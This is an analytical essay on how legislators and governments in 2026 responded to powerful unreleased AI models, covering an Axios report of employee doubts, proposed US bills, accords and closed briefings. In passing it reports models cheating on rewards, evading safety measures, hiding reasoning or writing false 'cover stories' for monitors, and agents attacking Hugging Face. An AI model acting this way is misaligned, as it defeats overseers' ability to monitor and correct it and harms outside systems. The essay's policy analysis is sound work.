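On the day of the Sydney hearing, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many came with proofs that a computer could check, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors.

An OpenAI executive had just crossed the Pacific to apologise because of an unreleased model. Yet the company openly advertised what an unreleased model could do in mathematics and apparently met no political resistance. Nobody seems to have reported an objection from any legislator.

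A more famous result came from Anthropic, where the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

A computer-checked proof can still mislead if the code states an easier problem than the real one or relies on an unproved assumption. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two organisations that support Lean and its main library of mathematics certified within about a day that the statement and the proof were correct. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records a separate check on computers at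 the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker found no errors.

The proof therefore looks sound, but mathematicians have barely begun to understand it. Rubinstein's guide for human readers was a 265-page draft on 22 November, and it reduced the hypothesis to thirteen claims that it didn't itself prove outright. The Clay Mathematics Institute will award its $1 million prize only after publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof also doesn't show what Claude can do alone. Alpöge says he steered the research towards a promising approach, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

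The delay before disclosure was only five days. Alpöge says he made the discovery late on 15 November. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so he asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he could announce it.

The political quiet that followed is weak evidence of acceptance. The announcement came out on a Friday, and by the next Tuesday attention had shifted to the Axios report. The announcement also didn't say which version of Claude Alpöge had used, so people couldn't object to an unreleased model unless they guessed one was involved. OpenAI's manuscripts are better evidence, since they had been public for seven weeks and people knew the model behind them was unreleased. Some of the silence may still have been approval or indifference, as with the Olympiad model.

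### What employees told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that controlling those models in tests was difficult, if not impossible. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

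According to the sources, part of the problem is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and earns rewards for passing tests. More capable models are better at cheating to earn these rewards, and may get around safety measures to do it.

The sources also said that researchers were becoming less able to see how the models reason. They said the newest models write out less of their thinking, and the most advanced have sometimes hidden it or written a false "cover story" for human monitors. If that is right, METR's reassuring finding from the spring that models had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems may no longer hold. The results of METR's second exercise should help show whether it does.

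An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed an early stage of training for one recent model to improve security. In the remarks Axios quoted, neither spokesperson disputed what the employees said about the models.

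Anthropic's reply is also relevant to a remedy some people in the industry favour: keeping the best models inside the companies and selling limited access through products for business or science. That would make the release gap permanent. Business Today reports that researchers warned internal testing and use are risky too. The attack on Hugging Face supports their warning, since one of the models involved had never been released.

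The Axios article contains no test scores, failure rates or logs, and neither company is known to have published any in response. "Difficult, if not impossible, to contain" could describe a model that breaks its rules in one run out of ten thousand or in every other run. Some of the two dozen sources worked outside the two companies, and colleagues tend to hear the same stories, so the sources might be describing only a handful of events.

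Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) dismissed the report as "FUD", meaning fear, uncertainty and doubt. Companies do sometimes boast by warning about their own products, but that seems unlikely here, because staff who hold shares gain little by saying that the next product may never go on sale. Several of these employees also accused their executives of being out of touch with the risks. Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price for the first time that morning, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, though nothing shows that the report caused the fall.

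The doubts may have been widely known within AI companies before they became public. Andrew Curran, who comments on AI, wrote that attitudes among the people he knew at AI companies began to change in June. This is one man's impression, but if he is right, the public learned of the doubts about five months after insiders did.

### Whether doubts about control made the difference

One reading of these events is that people had accepted the existence of powerful unreleased models until they heard testimony that the companies might not be able to control them. The public had known since July that an unreleased model took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and since October that one could produce new mathematics. Most of the new information in the Axios report was about whether anyone could control the models, rather than what they could do. Democratic legislators demanded action the same day,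 citing the employees' alarm and the imminent risk.

The best comparison is OpenAI's work in mathematics, which revealed an impressive unreleased model without suggesting that the company had lost control of it. Politicians did not object, so a model's existence and ability alone don't seem to provoke objections, at least when the ability is in something as harmless as pure mathematics.

It is harder to show that testimony was decisive. An agent that gets around a refusal is evidence of poor control whether or not an employee says so, and Albanese protested about such an agent two months before the Axios report. Executives had also given similar warnings. In September Amodei called for slower progress, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,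 proposed "common limits" for the whole industry, according to Freedom Bunker.

Perhaps people reacted to who was speaking. Listeners can assume that an executive who warns of a danger is dealing with it, but not when his own staff say he doesn't grasp how serious it is.

Damage to outsiders explains the anger in Australia but not the reaction in November, because Axios reported no new victims. The November reaction may also have been building for months. The Axios report followed a summer of intrusions and came four days after the Riemann proof and two days after Pachocki's essay. If people have thresholds of the kind Granovetter described, almost any further news might have triggered the outcry, and observers would attribute too much of it to the event that came just before.

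Some of the critics may have objected to the secrecy as much as the danger. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees. Party politics may also have influenced the reaction, since the legislators quoted that day were all Democrats and the president was a Republican.

The critics also objected to different things. Neera Tanden, a former adviser to President Biden, argued that companies shouldn't release technology they can't control. A company could agree with her and keep using the model internally, as OpenAI and Anthropic were doing. The activist Melanie D'Arrigo told the companies to "pull the plug", and only an objection like hers rules out accepting undisclosed or internal models.

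On this evidence, doubts about whether the companies can control their internal models explain the objections better than the models' existence does, but we can't yet reliably separate the effect of the employees' testimony from that of the earlier incidents. If METR's next results show that the companies can control these models and the objections fade, fear of losing control was probably the main cause. If the objections continue despite such results, secrecy or party politics would be a better explanation.

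## The record of political responses in 2026

Congress had been arguing about AI since the summer when Axios reported on 24 November that AI company employees doubted they could control their newest models. By early December, many bills had been introduced but none had become law. President Trump opposed slowing the technology down and preferred voluntary agreements, yet his administration had taken the year's strongest action against particular models. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays Reuters, the US government forced Anthropic in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The government therefore very likely interrupted the launch of Claude Fable 5, but its reasons remain unclear.

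### What officials did, and how quickly

| Date in 2026 | Trigger | Who acted | Action | Legal force | Days since the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Unclear | Trump administration | Made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models | Compulsory, according to Reuters | Unknown |
| 23 July | OpenAI's admission on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face | Representatives Lieu and Moran | AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | 2 |
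| Early September | The same admission | Senator Hawley | Investigation of OpenAI | Inquiry | About 50 |
| 24 September | No single event | Senators Coons, Britt, Schatz and Lankford | Disclosure bill | Bill | 65 from the admission |
| 29 September | Probably Amodei's call on 12 September to slow down | Trump and six companies | White House accord | Voluntary | 17 |
| 30 September | Unknown, but before OpenAI's admission | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Confirmed an inquiry into several AI companies | Inquiry | Unknown |
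| 4 October | The accord | Trump | Put Jay Clayton in charge of a task force | Executive decision | 5 |
| 24–25 November | The Axios report | Senators Kelly, Schatz, Van Hollen and Sanders | Demands for action | None | 0 to 1 |
| 3 December | Perhaps the Axios report | Senator Schiff | MONITOR Act | Bill | 9 |
| By 4 December | The accord | Clayton's task force | Deadline of 31 December for hiring external auditors | Rests on the voluntary accord | At most 66 |

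Legislators were quicker to make statements than to take other action. Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, collected their demands from November. Mark Kelly wanted safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies. Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to leave the matter until next year, and Chris Van Hollen said that inaction was not an option. Only Bernie Sanders called for a pause in advanced AI development. The other three legislators' demands could in principle be met while the companies kept building powerful models and using them internally, as long as someone independent monitored them.

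Two months before his alarm in November, Schatz had already sponsored the disclosure bill with one other Democrat and two Republicans. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that the FTC would enforce the bill's requirements for certain AI companies.

The FTC was also investigating the industry. One of its officials confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI admitted its part in the attack on Hugging Face. The date of the confirmation is therefore not evidence that the attack caused the inquiry. Josh Hawley's investigation of OpenAI, which Axios also reported, was explicitly about the breach.

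The September accord included little that the companies had not already offered. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as mostly voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, though it did not rule out later regulation. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Trump described his approach as encouraging "self-policing".

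Clayton's task force, which the White House calls the SI Force (for "Super Intelligence"), then gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire the external auditors. The deadline is 93 days after the signing, which is fast by government standards. But the companies have only promised to meet it, so missing it would not break the law. The auditors' reports will also help the public only if someone publishes them.

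Advocacy groups had asked for more than the accord before it existed. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other organisations wrote to Senate leaders that companies had not been fully transparent about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. The groups wanted the government to set binding standards, and they wanted independent evaluators to examine models before companies deployed them "both internally and externally".

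### A bill that would have missed the attack behind it

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's admission. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could face a fine of $20 million a day, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

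Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face began in a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have applied to it.

The bill excludes tests for a sensible reason. Developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and a duty to report every provoked failure would overwhelm officials. It would work better to exclude only misbehaviour that stays inside the test and include anything that reaches somebody else's computers. As written, the bill has the same gap as the state laws on release.

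### The three bills of early December

In early December, legislators were considering three more ambitious bills. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff announced his MONITOR Act on 3 December in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and Republican Jay Obernolte had introduced in July.

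*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would test | How it deals with internal use | Who could block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
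| SAFE | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Tests before internal deployment as well as before release | The Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | Its main control is approval before release | The government, by refusing approval |
| FRONTIER, revised | Independent verification organisations | Disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models | The government, but without binding federal safety standards |

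SAFE deals with undisclosed capabilities most directly, because evaluators would see a model before the company's own staff began using it for real work. It would also let CAISI, the federal testing centre, limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would stop a company from deciding alone, and in private, to let one model build the next.

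SAFE would not necessarily lead to public disclosure. If CAISI received these powers but still didn't publish its research, more officials would know about internal models without voters learning much more.

MONITOR would require a licence for advanced models, with approval before release. This would turn the administration's current informal practice into law. A licence required only for release gives officials little control over models that a company does not release.

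Trahan's bill imposes the fewest rules, but its July version usefully covers developers before they release a model. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) says a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not it finishes or sells the model. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* explains that every such developer would have to produce transparency reports and incident reports. Those with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit.

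PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026) notes that the July version also exempted the assessment reports from freedom-of-information requests and gave the government 180 days to set up a confidential channel for reporting incidents. In November, Politico reported that Trahan's new version would widen the duty to report incidents, according to Lau and colleagues. It would also require disclosure and audits for "recursive self-improvement", in which a company leaves most of the work of developing the next model to AI. Since that work happens inside companies, the rule would apply to internal models based on what they do.

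Government evaluators don't depend on the company they test for their next contract, but they answer to a president who may want a particular result. Private evaluators are less exposed to pressure from the president but more dependent on the company, which pays them. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would bar fees that depend on the findings. This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but a company could still hire a more lenient evaluator the next year.

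The Commerce Secretary's power under SAFE to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill's duties would begin 18 months after it became law. If the president signed it on 1 March 2027, they would begin on 1 September 2028. A developer that used each new model internally for six months before releasing it could use three models in succession during those 18 months.

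The president might not sign these bills. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes, so a united Democratic party would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. In early December, SAFE was the only bill with a Republican sponsor, and it had only one.

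### Outside the United States

Governments outside the United States have less power over the developers, most of which are American. Australia's parliament secured an apology from OpenAI and a promise of faster warnings. In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called on 14 September for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A government update on AI a week earlier had listed no bill for frontier models.

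Europe had its law in place before the summer's incidents, so its officials could apply existing duties while Americans were still drafting theirs. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) write that a Council of Europe treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, backed by almost 50 nations, should enter into force in 2027. They don't claim that it would require anyone to report an internal model.

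After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for talking to China about AI incidents. Such a channel is sensible for two nuclear powers, but it also means that Beijing might hear about an accident at an American developer before American voters do. Something similar happened during the Korean War, when Moscow and Washington both knew that Soviet pilots were flying MiGs but did not tell the public.

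### The case against acting

AP reports that Trump regards AI as critical to global competition and as an engine of the stock market. He has dismissed calls to slow down as "negative forces". The competitive argument is stronger than that phrase suggests, because if the United States blocks a model and China builds an equally capable one, the danger remains and Washington has less influence over it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI to slow down but rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

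The strength of the argument depends on the rule. Telling a regulator about an internal model takes staff time but hardly delays the research, whereas a waiting period does delay it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes the legislative outline Amodei published on 30 November, which includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. The best closed models have lately been about four months ahead of the best open-weight ones, many of which are Chinese. If Chinese developers didn't wait as well, the wait would use up half to three-quarters of such a lead. That is an upper limit, because other research would continue in the meantime, but the loss isn't trivial.

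Some critics think the companies' enthusiasm for regulation is self-serving. OpenAI endorsed compulsory third-party reviews in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, and Anthropic followed with draft legislation in October. The draft would have overridden certain state laws, including California's. It would also have let the government block a model only through a federal judge, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage.

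The blog post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* accused Anthropic of protecting its business at the expense of safety. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He saw an honest reason for one of the weaknesses, which was that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse a power to shut models down in an emergency. Anthropic had reason to consider this, since the Pentagon had banned it in February and the US government had suspended its models in June.

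Anthropic's position changed noticeably in six weeks. Amodei's November outline calls for risk assessments before companies train or internally deploy advanced models, and for evaluators with "employee-like access". The company may have become more worried, or it may have been responding to the election result. Either way, if it had raised the alarm only to get weak rules, it would probably have kept proposing them.

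Others think both the companies and their critics in Washington exaggerate the danger. The best support for this view is that hardly anyone measures it against a baseline. In November, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported that four public chatbots had helped its staff plan terrorist attacks. Anthropic objected that the GAO hadn't tested what the same people could have found without a chatbot. The objection was fair, but Anthropic is poorly placed to make it because it publishes no failure rates for its own internal models.

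### Briefings behind closed doors

Politicians who learn of an alarming capability often ask for a private briefing, where they get more detail than a company or an intelligence agency would give in public. A few more people then know about the capability, but it remains secret from the public.

Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, object to this, citing the Senate's last attempt. In June 2023 they wrote to Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, asking him to hold public hearings and release the materials from off-the-record meetings on AI. He instead organised nine closed "AI Insight Forums", where technology executives met senators without press or public. The Senate published no comprehensive record. The resulting report mostly recommended new funding, and several bipartisan bills later died.

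Hickok and Rotenberg think the secrecy helped kill those bills, because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals well enough to push for them. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away. Congress also fails to pass bills after public hearings, so the secrecy can't be the only cause. Another cause is that committees protect their jurisdiction. When Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee on AI this November, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said that taking the issue away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

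Still, their objection fits Chwe's theory. A forum attended by many senators creates common knowledge among them, which should help them act together, but it doesn't inform voters, who can't reward a senator for acting on something they have never heard of or punish one for ignoring it. The executives in the room know both audiences and can tell senators and voters different things.

The Senate could publish who attended the closed session, which models they discussed and what the companies claimed about them, and withhold only details too dangerous for a public hearing, such as a method for defeating encryption. Rotenberg, who testified to the commission on the September 11 attacks, notes that it held public hearings and kept an open record on a subject at least as sensitive.

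More than two dozen House members have joined an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to respond quickly to incidents by using its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services to work out what happened. This should be faster than waiting for a hearing, but those contacts may talk only if the caucus keeps what they say confidential.

### What actually moved Congress

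The dates don't support the claim that politicians tolerated secret models until employees spoke up, and only then wrote laws.

The main ideas behind these political responses were older. In 2025 Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill requiring government testing before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The FRONTIER Act, like the Kill Switch Act, appeared two days after OpenAI's admission, but it grew out of a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan had released on 4 June (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). By 11 September Senate negotiators from both parties were discussing a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two days later Schiff called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising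 suggestions he had heard (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). He had expressed his views at least ten weeks before the Axios report, which his bill followed by nine days.

The proposed treatment of state laws did change in the autumn. The June draft, the July version of FRONTIER and the terms under negotiation in September would all have overridden at least some state laws, while the three December bills would leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift. The midterm elections explain it better than the Axios report does, because Trahan published an outline with the change on 19 November, 16 days after the elections and five days before the report. After the elections, she no longer needed to give Republicans so much to get a bill through the House.

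It is harder to say what the elections were about, since the NBC exit poll didn't separate AI from data centres. Hickok and Rotenberg report that voters favoured restrictions on data centres in 46 of 47 local ballot measures, but those votes concerned buildings, electricity and water. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that on 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits and protections for people's electricity bills. The July FRONTIER Act had made less progress and was still pending in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

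Concern about jobs also added to the political pressure on AI companies.

Even the hearings planned for January stem from tests of products that were on sale to anyone. Maggie Hassan, who is expected to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, had asked the GAO for its report on chatbots. In tests last spring, GAO staff got Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to help plan either a car bomb or a drone attack on the electrical grid, each in under 12 hours, and outside experts judged the plans workable. Hassan said one of the committee's first hearings would be on AI safety, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. OpenAI said its newer GPT-6 Astra refused the prompts behind the three responses that had broken the company's rules, so in this case the release of a later model may have reduced the danger.

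The clearest link between insiders and legislation came from a public statement in July rather than a leak. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Rep. Whitesides's office describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to the statement. The bill would have CAISI track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors on their own.

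The Axios report seems to have changed the tone of the debate more than the content of the bills. It gave legislators who already wanted rules a reason to say that they couldn't wait, and it may have made Sanders's call for a pause sound less eccentric. A better test of its influence will come when Democrats take over the committees. Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats' oversight plans include how AI companies disclose safety incidents. If members also use those hearings to ask what the companies are running internally, the employees will have changed what Congress examines.
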